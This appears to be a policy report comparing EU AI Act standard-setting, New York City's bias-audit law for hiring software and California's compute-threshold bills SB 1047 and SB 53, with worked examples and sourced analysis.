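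A harmonised standard could specify how much checking by the bank is enough. In February 2026, the European Commission described how such a standard is developed. It was replying to questions from the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions.

1. **Request.** The Commission asks a European standards organisation for standards on particular legal requirements. It sent its first request on AI in May 2023, more than a year before the EU published the final law, and replaced it in June 2025.
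2. **Drafting.** CEN and CENELEC had set up a committee for AI, called JTC 21, in June 2021. National standards bodies appoint its experts, who come from companies, universities, public authorities and campaign groups. They work by consensus. Seven Commission officials have registered as observers. They explain the law and comment on drafts, but do not write or vote.
3. **Enquiry and vote.** When a draft is ready, anyone can comment on it through a national standards body. The national bodies, such as DIN in Germany and AFNOR in France, then hold a formal vote.
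4. **Assessment.** The Commission checks whether the standard covers the legal requirements and meets the terms of the request.
5. **Presumption of compliance.** If the Commission is satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. The presumption then applies to the requirements that the standard covers. The Parliament and member states can still object, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the reference.

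Companies don't have to use the standard, but without it they have to make their own case that they comply.

The Commission's assessment is hard for any standard based on Article 10 to pass. Its checklist requires reproducible tests and a text that leaves no room for arbitrary choices, but drafters must also avoid interpreting legal requirements. For the bank's loans, the drafters might ask for two people to recheck a random sample of 1,000 labels. If the two found no errors, the bank could be 95% confident that the error rate was below about 0.3%. That would still allow up to about 300 wrong labels in the full set, so the standard would also have to set a maximum rate. Statisticians can work out the sample size needed to check for a given rate, but not what rate is acceptable to people whom the bank might wrongly refuse. It is hard to see how the committee could choose one without interpreting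 the law.

### "Strictly necessary"

JTC 21's working group on data ran into a similar problem elsewhere in Article 10. In *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)*, the group's convenor, Davenport (2025), asked how one could standardise the phrases "strictly necessary" and "cannot be effectively fulfilled". Both came from a paragraph that let developers of high-risk systems use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity or health, to look for bias, but only if this was strictly necessary and other data, including artificial data, would not be enough.

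Without data on ethnicity, the bank can test its score for ethnic bias only by guessing ethnicity from names and postcodes. A lawyer can argue about whether a guess is good enough in a particular case, but an engineer writing a standard for every high-risk system would need a general test, such as how often the guess may be wrong. There is no existing test for the engineer to copy.

Davenport's group was not writing a standard for the paragraph. He explained that it gave developers permission but required nothing of them, that there was little earlier work to build on, and that the committee lacked expertise in the subject. He said help would be welcome. The outline of a separate standard on bias contained the same request for help next to its section on how to measure bias. That gap matters more because looking for bias is compulsory.

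Lawmakers chose the words "strictly necessary" deliberately. In November 2025, the Commission proposed loosening this condition on the processing to "necessary". The Council of the EU's *Second Presidency compromise text* (February 2026) restored "strictly", and the final amendment kept it. The amendment also moved the permission out of Article 10 and extended it to developers and users of other AI systems. Engineers may find the phrase impossible to turn into a test, but legislators had argued over that word and decided to put privacy first, so briefing them on statistics would probably not have changed the result.

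Engineers outside the data group also struggled with this kind of language. Gornet's doctoral thesis at the Institut Polytechnique de Paris, *From trustworthy AI to technical standards* (2025), drew on interviews with JTC 21 experts. It reports that the Act's emphasis on ethics and fundamental rights confused these technical specialists, who were also under pressure to deliver good standards on time. European product standards had traditionally dealt with health and safety, such as whether a toy catches fire, but JTC 21 had to write standards that would also protect people from discrimination.

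Some of this confusion came from unfamiliarity with the law, which lawyers could have cleared up. But the experts were right that legislators had left them questions of value. Gornet found that standards organisations avoid such questions by keeping their texts general, and warned that JTC 21's main standard, on trustworthiness, might largely repeat existing legal and ethical requirements. If so, a bank that looked there for the meaning of "best extent possible" would find the same words. This is a prediction, because Gornet finished the thesis in March 2025, when the standards were still drafts.

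Gornet recommends writing standards for particular uses instead of for AI in general. A standard for credit scoring could define a default and set a maximum error rate for loan records, which would help the bank far more. This approach would also require many more standards, and JTC 21 has struggled to finish the first few.

### Who writes the standards

CEN and CENELEC don't publish a list of JTC 21's members, and their code of conduct forbids participants from revealing who else attended a meeting. For *Bias baked in*, Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, searched LinkedIn and other websites for people who took part in JTC 21 and counted 143.

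| Affiliation | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

Companies and consultancies make up 55% of the members. In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), the European Commission accepted that industry had the majority and called this "a functional feature" of highly technical standards. The Commission put the membership at more than 200, said it had no official breakdown, and added that civil society was better represented than in work on other safety laws.

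A year later, the Commission gave the Ombudsman a different picture, citing a questionnaire that JTC 21's own task group on inclusiveness had launched in March 2025. According to the questionnaire, civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. The two results may conflict less than they seem to, because some of the independents may be consultants, whom Corporate Europe Observatory grouped with industry, and neither method covers everyone. The campaigners' count leaves out at least a quarter of the members and relies on what people say about themselves online. The questionnaire came from a group that wanted to show, or improve, the committee's diversity.

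Headcounts are a crude measure of influence. An official on one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that at most five people actually write the standards. Large companies can also join the national bodies of several countries. One expert described a meeting where people from seven countries supported each other and turned out to "have the same line manager". Gornet found that experts from large companies tend to work in teams, while academics and campaigners struggle to find the time and money to take part.

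The Commission told the Ombudsman that applying the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups would exclude companies that make AI systems and deprive the committee of knowledge it needs. This is a fair reason to include those companies but a weaker reason for secrecy, since their engineers could contribute just as much if the public knew who employed them.

### Why the standards are late

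JTC 21 missed the April 2025 deadline. According to the European Parliament's research service, the Commission extended it to August 2025, and the committee missed that date too. In slides for national governments (Council of the EU, *Standards in support of AI Act*, 2025), the committee's secretariat gave the new deadline as August 2026. By then, CEN and CENELEC had adopted one of the standards.

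We can't measure how much each cause contributed to the delay, but the original deadline was much shorter than standards usually take. The Commission's first request, in May 2023, allowed 23 months. European standards take six years on average, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026), and the Commission now wants to cut this to four. At the average pace, the standards would arrive in 2029. The Commission has used harmonised standards since the 1980s and must have known how long they take, so it seems to have gambled on unusually fast work rather than misunderstood the process.

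The secretariat attributed the delay mostly to workload. It said that the standards were complex and the first of their kind, that consensus took time, and that many of the experts were new to drafting. A late committee has an interest in giving such reasons, but Davenport's appeals for help suggest that the shortage of expertise was real.

Misunderstanding about what a standard for this law should look like also played a part. The demand for error-free data was not a cause, because the Council had softened it before the Commission sent its first request. When Commission officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, two months before the deadline, they still found basic problems with the level of technical detail, the scope of the standards and how they fitted together. This may be partly because the work started from a draft of the law, and the Commission had to revise its request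 after the final version came out.

The best evidence of lobbying concerns ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI. An expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that large technology companies pushed JTC 21 to adopt it for the Act's requirements on quality management. The Commission ruled it out because "risk" in the standard means risk to the organisation, whereas in the Act it means risk to people's health, safety and rights. For a bank, the first kind includes lending to somebody who never repays, and the second includes wrongly turning down an applicant.

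The dispute was partly a real misunderstanding over a word, but companies that already followed the international standard stood to save money if the EU accepted it. Corporate Europe Observatory says the dispute delayed work on quality management by more than a year, and some of its interviewees suspected that large companies wanted the delay. These accounts are anonymous, and the organisation that collected them has a strong view of the industry. The dispute can't by itself explain why the other standards are even later, because quality management was the first standard that JTC 21 finished.

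Unrealistic timing and a heavy workload probably caused most of the delay to the standards. Misunderstandings about their form made it worse, and lobbying may have delayed one of them by a year.

### The Digital Omnibus

By late 2025, companies had no standards to follow for the high-risk duties due to start in August 2026. Industry and some governments raised this with the Commission, according to the law firm Cooley, and on 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the duties. The Parliament approved a final text on 16 June 2026 and the Council on 29 June. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) took effect on 27 July, six days before the duties would have started.

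Stand-alone systems such as credit-scoring tools and hiring software now have until 2 December 2027 to comply, 16 months longer than before. AI safety components in regulated products such as medical devices have until 2 August 2028, a year longer. Governments also got an extra year to open regulatory sandboxes.

In the preamble, the legislators blame both the late standards and member states that were slow to set up their authorities and arrangements for conformity assessment, so finishing the standards on time would not have solved the whole problem.

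The legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real, and complains that the EU only gave itself more time while leaving excessive demands in place. This is largely right about Article 10, where legislators amended other parts but left the sentence about errors unchanged. Yet if the main problem was a deadline that no committee could meet, more time was a sensible remedy. It will help the bank only if JTC 21 uses it to decide how many errors are acceptable.

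So far, companies can rely on one harmonised standard. CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286, on quality management, in July 2026, and it gained legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of digital regulation. That was 41 months after the first request, much faster than the European average. The standard mainly supports compliance with Article 17, which requires developers to have a documented system for managing quality, although CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says that it "changes everything". A bank that follows the standard can presume that it has met that requirement, but gets no such presumption for its loan records. The other standards, including those on data and bias, were still in development as of October 2026.

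The process also remains hard to follow from outside. On 27 November, European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission to be more transparent about how the AI standards are made (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

The Act lets the Commission write its own "common specifications" if the standards are late or inadequate. In February 2026 the Commission had no plans to do so, though it said it might issue guidance to fill the gaps. If neither guidance nor a standard on data arrives by December 2027, the bank will have to persuade a regulator on its own that 690 wrong labels, or 566, was the best it could do.

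## New York City's bias audits for hiring software

New York City put a formula for measuring bias in its rules, whereas the EU left a committee to work out the method. Local Law 144, which the city council passed in 2021, bars employers from using certain hiring software unless an independent auditor has tested it within the past year for bias by sex and race. No other jurisdiction had required such audits of commercial software. The city began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023. When Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues checked 391 employers that autumn for *Null Compliance* (2024), only 18 had posted an audit.

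### What employers have to do

Large employers receive far more applications than their staff can read, so many use software to score or reject applicants. The hospital group NYU Langone Health reported 368,536 applications for 12,796 posts in one year, or about 29 for each, in a comment on DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* (2023), the city's page for the law's rules.

DCWP is the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, the city agency that enforces the law. Its guidance, DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), gives employers three main duties:

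1. **Audit.** Every year, somebody with no financial interest in the employer or the software's vendor, and no part in developing or using the tool, must test it for bias.
2. **Publication.** The employer must post a summary of the results on the jobs section of its website, or link to one. The summary includes the number of applicants whose sex or race is unknown.
3. **Notice.** Candidates who live in the city must hear about the tool, and what it assesses, at least 10 business days before the employer uses it.

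The law covers software used in screening applicants as well as in the final choice, but not software that looks for people who haven't applied. It places no duties on vendors, mainly because most are probably outside the city's jurisdiction, as Groves, Metcalf, Kennedy and colleagues (2024) explain in *Auditing Work*. Employers face penalties of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

Local Law 144 sets no pass mark for the audit. An employer can publish a very poor result and keep using the tool without breaking this law, though it may be breaking other laws against discrimination. The law also doesn't give applicants a general right to a human reviewer. The notice they receive only has to explain how to request an accommodation under other laws, for example because of a disability.

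### The impact ratio

If a tool accepts or rejects people, the auditor first works out each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants whom the tool advances. Then

impact ratio = the group's selection rate / the highest selection rate of any group.

Suppose that 1,000 people apply for a job and all state their race. (The figures are invented.)

| Group | Applicants | Advanced | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
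|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 500 | 200 | 40% | 1.00 |
| Asian | 200 | 76 | 38% | 0.95 |
| Black | 200 | 68 | 34% | 0.85 |
| Hispanic | 85 | 30 | 35% | 0.88 |
| Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | 15 | 3 | 20% | 0.50 |

The auditor repeats the calculation for men and women, and for combinations such as Black women. Four of the five ratios here are above 0.8, the threshold in the federal 80% rule. The employer can leave out the fifth because that group makes up less than 2% of the data.

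For tools that give scores instead of decisions, the auditor replaces the selection rate with a scoring rate, the share of a group that scores above the median of the whole sample. If 60 of 100 men and 90 of 200 women score above the median, the rates are 60% and 45%, and the women's impact ratio is 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75.

### What the ratio cannot show

Leaving out small groups makes statistical sense because a few people can change a group's ratio substantially. If the tool had advanced two more of the 15 Pacific Islanders, their ratio would have risen from 0.50 to 0.83. But the exemption repeatedly excludes the same groups. In the audits that Wright and colleagues read, employers omitted 20% of the ratios because the groups were too small, and most of these were for Indigenous groups.

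Missing data is a bigger problem. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024, 116 in total, and calculated how far the gaps could change the results. If a group has *a* known applicants, of whom *s* advanced, and another *x* applicants didn't state their race, the group's true selection rate lies between

s / (a + x) and (s + x) / (a + x).

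If 100 more people had applied for the job above without stating their race, the selection rate for Black applicants could be anywhere from 68/300 to 168/300. With the White rate held at 40%, the ratio could be anywhere from 0.57 to 1.40. These extremes assume that all 100 were Black, which is very unlikely. If the 100 had the same racial mix as the other applicants, 20 of them would be Black and the ratio would be between 0.77 and 1.00, so it could still be below 0.8.

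In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was missing, and in several, applicants with missing data far outnumbered the rest. Gerchick and colleagues found that 70% of the impact ratios could fall below 0.8 under the extreme assumption about these applicants, and 28% under the milder one. An employer could narrow the range of possible ratios by publishing how many of these applicants advanced, but the law doesn't require it to.

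The scoring rate can also hide discrimination completely. If 100 men and 100 women take a test and half of each group score above the median, the ratio is 1. But if the top 50 men all scored above 90 and the top 50 women scored between 60 and 70, an employer who interviews only people scoring above 80 will interview no women. Holistic AI, a company that carries out these audits, warned the city in January 2023 that scores bunched into two clusters could make the metric misleading, but the final rule still uses the median.

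The ratio also doesn't measure whether the tool picks good employees. Software that rejected people at random would get a ratio close to 1 for every large group. Gerchick and colleagues found auditing that came close to this, using a random-number function to make up applicants' scores. The rules allow "test data" when an employer has too few records, but set no standards for it. Conversely, a tool with a low ratio may measure a skill that the job needs, and an employer who can show this may be able to justify using the tool under federal law.

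An applicant who learns that a tool has an impact ratio of 0.75 also can't tell whether a human would be fairer, because no law requires employers to publish a ratio for human screening. One commenter on the city's rules described the usual alternative as somebody scanning a CV for 10 seconds and going with their gut.

### How the rule narrowed the law

The 2021 law covers tools based on "machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics, or artificial intelligence" that issue a score, classification or recommendation, but only if the employer uses this output to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". That sounds broad, since a recruiter who reads a score next to each CV surely gets some help from it.

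DCWP proposed detailed rules in September 2022, revised them in December and published the final version in April 2023. According to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a tool "substantially assists" under the final rule only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way, such as by human judgment.

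Two employers could therefore buy the same tool and have different duties. An employer that gives the tool's score 40% of the weight, and the interview and experience 30% each, needs an audit. Another might give the score and the interview 35% each, and experience 30%. Because the score doesn't outweigh the interview, this employer needs no audit unless it lets the score overrule other evidence. A recruiter who reads everything and forms a view may not know what the weights are. Software that rejects people before anyone reads their applications would still seem to need an audit, because nothing else counts at that stage.

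In practice, each employer decides for itself whether the law applies, and applicants have no formal way to challenge the decision.

The final rule widened one part of the definition. An earlier draft covered only models that their makers had refined using cross-validation or separate training and testing data, and DCWP dropped that condition, according to Paul Hastings' *The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection Issues Final Rules*. The rule requires that a computer helped choose the inputs and their weights. An ordinary regression formula can meet that requirement, so Groves and colleagues are mistaken when they write that the rule covers only deep learning.

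### What employers published

For the compliance study, Wright and colleagues trained 155 Cornell University students to search employers' websites as a job seeker would, for up to 30 minutes each, in October and November 2023. Most of the employers came from a list of those that had hired Cornell graduates, so the results reflect professional jobs better than jobs in shops or warehouses.

| Employers | Number | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
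|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 (5%) | 12 (4%) |
| Without open jobs there | 124 | 4 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

This doesn't mean 95% of the employers broke the law. Some may not use such software, or may have decided that theirs falls outside the definition. Others may have emailed their notices to applicants, which the students could not see because they didn't apply for any jobs. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider who finds nothing can't tell whether the employer is breaking the law. Consumer Reports contacted the employers for the study, and of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

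The published audits were of little use to applicants. Even trained students often could not find them within half an hour, and fewer than a third of the documents they identified as audits were audits. None of the reports explained enough to help someone decide whether to apply.

The results also looked suspiciously good. Of 386 impact ratios in the published audits, nine were below 0.8, although the study also gives the share above 0.8 as 96%, which doesn't quite match. Employers have a reason to hide bad results, because a low ratio could help a federal investigator or an applicant's lawyer. A single continuing violation of Local Law 144 can cost at most $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case can cost much more. Several auditors said they had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

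Gerchick and colleagues found worse results in their larger collection, where 53% of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. Both findings can be true because each audit contains many ratios. But employers did publish many audits with poor results, so fear of lawsuits can't be the only reason audits are scarce.

### What the auditors said

Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 auditors and other practitioners in the second half of 2023. The arithmetic was easy, but the data was hard to get because vendors usually hold it and the law doesn't oblige them to share it. One auditor described the vendor as the only adversary in the process.

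Some of the data was invented. One client had no records of applicants' gender and assumed a 50/50 split because that is the split in the US population. Some auditors guessed race from names, which the city's rules forbid. Another interviewee pointed out that an auditor acting in bad faith could easily pick rows of data that gave "stellar results". Cen and Alur (2024) likewise note in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the rules leave auditors to decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

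Some clients said they didn't collect data on ethnicity or gender because it was sensitive, and wrongly concluded that their tools could not be biased. The auditors disagreed about their role. Some thought advising a client would compromise their independence, while others thought they could not do a proper audit without first helping the client organise its data.

These interviews are good evidence of what can go wrong, but not of how often it does. The researchers sent 42 invitations, and the people who accepted mostly sell audits or related services, so stricter rules could bring them more business.

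### Enforcement

DCWP mostly waits for complaints. Its guidance asks people who complain to identify the tool and its type, but someone whose employer never sent a notice is unlikely to know either.

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement of the law "ineffective". According to DLA Piper, 75% of the test calls the Comptroller's staff made to the city's 311 hotline never reached DCWP. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was advised to complain to the employer. DCWP had reviewed 32 companies that had published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems among the same companies. DCWP had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, which could have supplied the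 expertise it lacked.

DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations and partly accepted another. But it declined to look for violations without a complaint, to study why it received so few complaints, or to investigate all of the Comptroller's 17 findings. Wright and colleagues had written that the law gives DCWP no power to investigate proactively. The Comptroller concluded that DCWP does have this power, and DCWP cited limited resources in its defence, which suggests that the Comptroller was right.

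Enforcement may now be getting tougher. In a client alert, *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale tells companies to expect more aggressive action under Sam Levine, who became DCWP's commissioner early in 2026 and has more money and staff. The city council also held an oversight hearing on AI in October 2026. Law firms and audit companies gain business when employers worry about enforcement, so their forecasts deserve some caution. Timko and Schmidt's firm, DCI Consulting, produced a fifth of the audit reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected.

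### Why so few audits?

The council seems to have misjudged what publishing audits would achieve. The law relies on applicants to read the results and avoid biased employers, and on embarrassment to make employers buy better tools. But applicants could barely find the audits, and employers with bad results had good reason to hide them. Researchers have, however, inferred the council's beliefs mostly from the law's design. Some of the press made a cruder mistake, reporting that companies would have to prove their software "isn't sexist or racist". DCWP avoided this mistake, explaining in its guidance that the law does not require any action based on the results.

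Groves and colleagues blame industry lobbying for the narrow definition. They analysed the 46 comments from the last round of consultation, in January 2023. Vendors and hiring platforms generally complained that the law was too broad. Civil society groups often asked DCWP to remove the words "substantially assist", fearing that employers would use them to exempt themselves, but the words stayed in.

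The dates don't fit some interviewees' claim that this language was a last-minute addition. The phrase was already in the 2021 law, which DCWP could interpret but not rewrite. The law firm Proskauer notes that the final rule "retain[ed]" the narrow reading from the proposed rules. The January comments may have helped keep that reading but can't have created it. Interviewees who knew how the law came about said that vendors and large employers had lobbied to weaken the definition, and this could have happened earlier. Some of the researchers had submitted comments on the civil society side.

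Weak enforcement is the best documented of the three explanations, but the law's definition of a covered tool probably matters more. Better inspectors would have caught missing notices and poor audits among employers that admit the law applies to them, but would have had much more trouble with an employer who says the score counts no more than the interview. Wright and colleagues recommend covering any tool that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however the employer says it uses the result. This would make more employers pay for audits, including some whose recruiters barely look at the scores, but it would also let DCWP treat a missing audit as a violation.

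One auditor defended the law as "the first pancake", which always turns out badly but has to come before the better ones. This defence has some merit. Auditors told Groves and colleagues that the law had got clients to document their AI systems and discuss how they use them. One employer told Consumer Reports that it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York. The audit company Eticas built software to automate the required tests, and its staff described the problems they ran into so that other cities and states could learn from them (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, 2025). Gerchick and colleagues also drew on what went wrong when they recommended changes such as a central public register of audits and error ranges that account for missing data.

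So far, people have learned more from the law about audits than about hiring. To find out whether hiring has become fairer, researchers would need comparable audits of the same tools over several years. Gerchick and colleagues found 25 audit reports from 2023, but only 13 of them were followed by another in 2024.

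## California's computing threshold: a vetoed bill and its successor

Employers in New York City could avoid the audit law by describing their software differently. California's legislators chose a test based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, which depends less on a company's own description. In 2024 they passed SB 1047, which put safety duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and asked a group of experts for advice. A year later he signed SB 53, a milder law that uses the same threshold.

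### Counting operations

A language model consists of parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts, and it learns from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, a computer needs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition), and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. Engineers therefore estimate

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

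The largest Llama 3.1 model, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That gives

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

Training the model took nearly four times the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but well below California's threshold of 10^26. To reach California's, Meta would have had to train it on about 41 trillion tokens. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, the formula includes only those parameters.

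The compute that goes into leading models has grown about fourfold a year, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Newsom's experts produced. At that rate, a developer at the EU's threshold would reach California's in only about 20 months.

### Why lawmakers chose compute

Compute has practical advantages as a proxy for danger. A developer can estimate it before training starts, and so knows by then whether the law will apply, but can test a model's abilities only after training and count its users only after release. Engineers also have fairly settled methods for counting operations, and the data centre's operator may be able to check the figure.

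That last advantage matters because a rule may achieve little if each company decides for itself whether the rule applies, a warning Bommasani and colleagues draw from the study of New York City's hiring law. A compute threshold has the same weakness unless someone outside the company can check how much computing it uses. SB 1047 would have partly addressed this by requiring operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough capacity to train a covered model. The smallest cluster covered by the bill could perform 10^26 operations in under 12 days at full speed.

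Compute is only a rough indicator of a model's danger, though, and it becomes less reliable as training methods improve. Suppose, purely for illustration, that better methods halve the compute needed for a given level of ability every year. A developer could then match a 2024 model that took 10^26 FLOP with only 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026, which is below California's threshold.

Developers can also distill a large model by training a small one on its outputs. Training a model with 30 billion parameters on 5 trillion tokens takes 9 × 10^23 FLOP, less than 1% of California's threshold, even if the model picks up many of the large one's abilities. It isn't clear whether a regulator should add the large model's compute to the total. Developers also now let models work through a problem at length before answering, which takes more computing power each time someone uses the model. This can make a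 model much better at hard tasks without increasing its training compute.

Bommasani and colleagues concluded that lawmakers should not rely on compute alone, and that it may work best as an easy first filter. The EU's law is closer to this advice than California's, because the European regulator can also consider other evidence, such as test results or the number of business users, and a scientific panel can alert it to risky models below the compute threshold. Neither SB 1047 nor SB 53 contains such provisions.

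### What was wrong with SB 1047?

Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. He wanted to prevent disasters such as AI-assisted biological attacks, or cyberattacks that cause at least $500 million in damage. Legislators amended the bill several times before passing it in late August. Its critics found real faults, misread some clauses, and objected to others that they understood correctly.

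The bill required developers to be able to shut a model down in an emergency. In the April draft of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), this meant stopping the model and all its copies on every computer in the possession of "a person". A company that publishes its model for anyone to download can't do that, because the copies are on other people's machines. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, warned that the clause would kill open-source AI.

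Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024), a commentary that mostly defends the bill, calls her claim an ambiguous case. A June amendment limited the duty to copies "controlled by a developer" but left the words "a covered model" without that limit, and only the August amendments fixed both phrases. Brookings also writes that earlier versions had clearly required the developer's control, but that doesn't match the April wording. The bill's unclear wording was a drafting flaw, and the critics helped get it corrected.

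Another flaw in the April draft was that it treated any altered copy of a model as a "derivative", however much work had gone into altering it. Someone could have retrained a published model at enormous expense and left the original developer with the legal duties. Under the version that the California Legislature passed, anyone who spent more than $10 million and used at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP to retrain a covered model counted as the developer of the retrained model.

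The fix may have introduced a new mistake. The definition of a derivative now included copies retrained with computing power below the limit, "the cost of which" exceeded $10 million. On one reading, this excluded cheap alterations, even though Brookings points out that people could remove the safeguards from open models for less than $2.50. A court might have read the clause more sensibly. But better drafting couldn't have settled the disagreement over how far a company should be responsible for what strangers do with a model it gives away.

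**Cost.** Opponents often claimed that the bill would burden startups and academics. By August this was a misreading, since a newly trained model was covered only if it used more than 10^26 FLOP and the computing cost more than $100 million. The two limits meet when a dollar buys 10^18 operations. If the price then halves, a developer needs 2 × 10^26 FLOP before the law applies, so the cost limit would have kept small companies out as computing became cheaper. It would also have let more powerful models through. (Bommasani and colleagues describe the bill's threshold as one of cost alone, which is a small misreading on the experts' side.)

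The claim about startups had more basis in April, when the bill also covered any model likely to match the performance of one trained with 10^26 FLOP in 2024. As methods improved, ever smaller developers would have met that test, which legislators later dropped. Drafters had also left the words "in 2024" in part of the definition by accident, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee.

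A group of Caltech researchers objected that nobody could guarantee the safety of every possible use of a model. They were right about the technology. Testers can show that a model has a dangerous ability by getting it to use that ability, but a failed attempt doesn't show that the ability is absent. The April draft asked for something close to such a guarantee. To earn an exemption, a developer had to "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability before training, when there was no model to test.

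By the time the researchers wrote, however, the bill asked for "reasonable assurance" and stated that this did not mean full certainty, so they were criticizing a requirement that legislators had already softened. In August, Wiener changed the phrase again to "reasonable care", a standard that courts have applied for centuries. Calvin writes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that Wiener also stopped requiring developers to specify their tests before training, since testing is a gradual process. Calvin worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which backed the bill, so he had reason to present the changes as improvements, but this one fits how engineers work.

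The startup investor Y Combinator promoted the mistaken idea that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse". The April draft did require a senior officer to certify compliance under penalty of perjury, but perjury in California means stating something you know is false, so an honest prediction that proved wrong would not have counted. The draft also excused honest errors about the exemption if the developer reported them promptly and stopped running the model. A prosecutor with a grudge could perhaps have abused the perjury clause, which the August amendments removed.

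Some of the misreadings may have been deliberate. Wiener explained the perjury clause in a letter to Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm. According to Brookings, Andreessen Horowitz replied with a different false claim, that the bill covered anyone who retrained a model, whatever the cost. The April definition of a developer was loose enough to cause confusion, because it included anyone who "otherwise has responsibility" for a model. Still, both firms invest in AI companies, and each error made the bill look worse for those companies than it was.

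Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, asked for a change to the bill's enforcement that had little to do with misunderstanding. It wanted the state to sue only when harm had occurred or was imminent, and Wiener mostly agreed. Brookings considers this the most significant amendment and thinks it made the bill much less protective. Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) reports that the company still worried about the remaining powers over audits. Anthropic argued that rigid rules did not suit such a young technology, and it may have been right, though it was also one of the few companies the state could have sued.

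### The veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) to the Senate, he agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting. But he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" when small, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also complained that it ignored where people use a system and whether the system makes important decisions or handles sensitive data.

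The first objection fairly describes the proxy's main weakness, but addressing it would require a broader law. The second reflects a disagreement about whether to regulate models or their uses, which also divides the writers on definitions. Newsom overstated this objection when he wrote that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. The bill's duties applied to the whole model, but they concerned mass casualties and damage on a similar scale.

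Brice (2024) reported in *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* that the technology industry had campaigned hard against the bill. Newsom's veto message doesn't mention the campaign, and nobody outside his office can say how much it influenced him. He later signed SB 53, which has the same threshold of 10^26 FLOP and also ignores how people use a model. SB 53 limits most of its duties to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so it regulates small developers less than the bill he vetoed. Either he changed his mind about the threshold or it was never his main concern.

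### The working group and SB 53

Newsom asked three people to lead the expert group: Li, who had opposed SB 1047; Jennifer Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. They published a draft in March 2025 and received more than 60 responses. At least a quarter came from each of academia, business and civil society. The final report came out on 17 June.

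It does not support or oppose any bill. Its main advice is to make companies publish more about their models and then check what they publish. It also recommends protecting whistleblowers, giving legal safe harbours to outside researchers who test models, and setting up a system for reporting incidents. It advises lawmakers to choose thresholds that fit their aims and are easy to change.

Three weeks later, Wiener used this advice to expand SB 53, which had been a narrower bill, according to his office's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. The table compares the vetoed bill with the new law, using the copy of the law on GovBuddy's bill-tracking site (*SB 53*, 2025).

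| Matter | SB 1047 as passed | SB 53 as signed | Link to the experts' report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Above 10^26 FLOP and $100 million | Above 10^26 FLOP, including later retraining | Against its advice not to use compute alone |
| Who has the main duties | Every developer of a covered model | Developers with revenue above $500 million | Partial: it accepts revenue as a way to spare startups but warns against general company measures |
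| Changing the threshold | An agency sets it by regulation | An agency recommends changes each year | Strong: the criteria for the review match |
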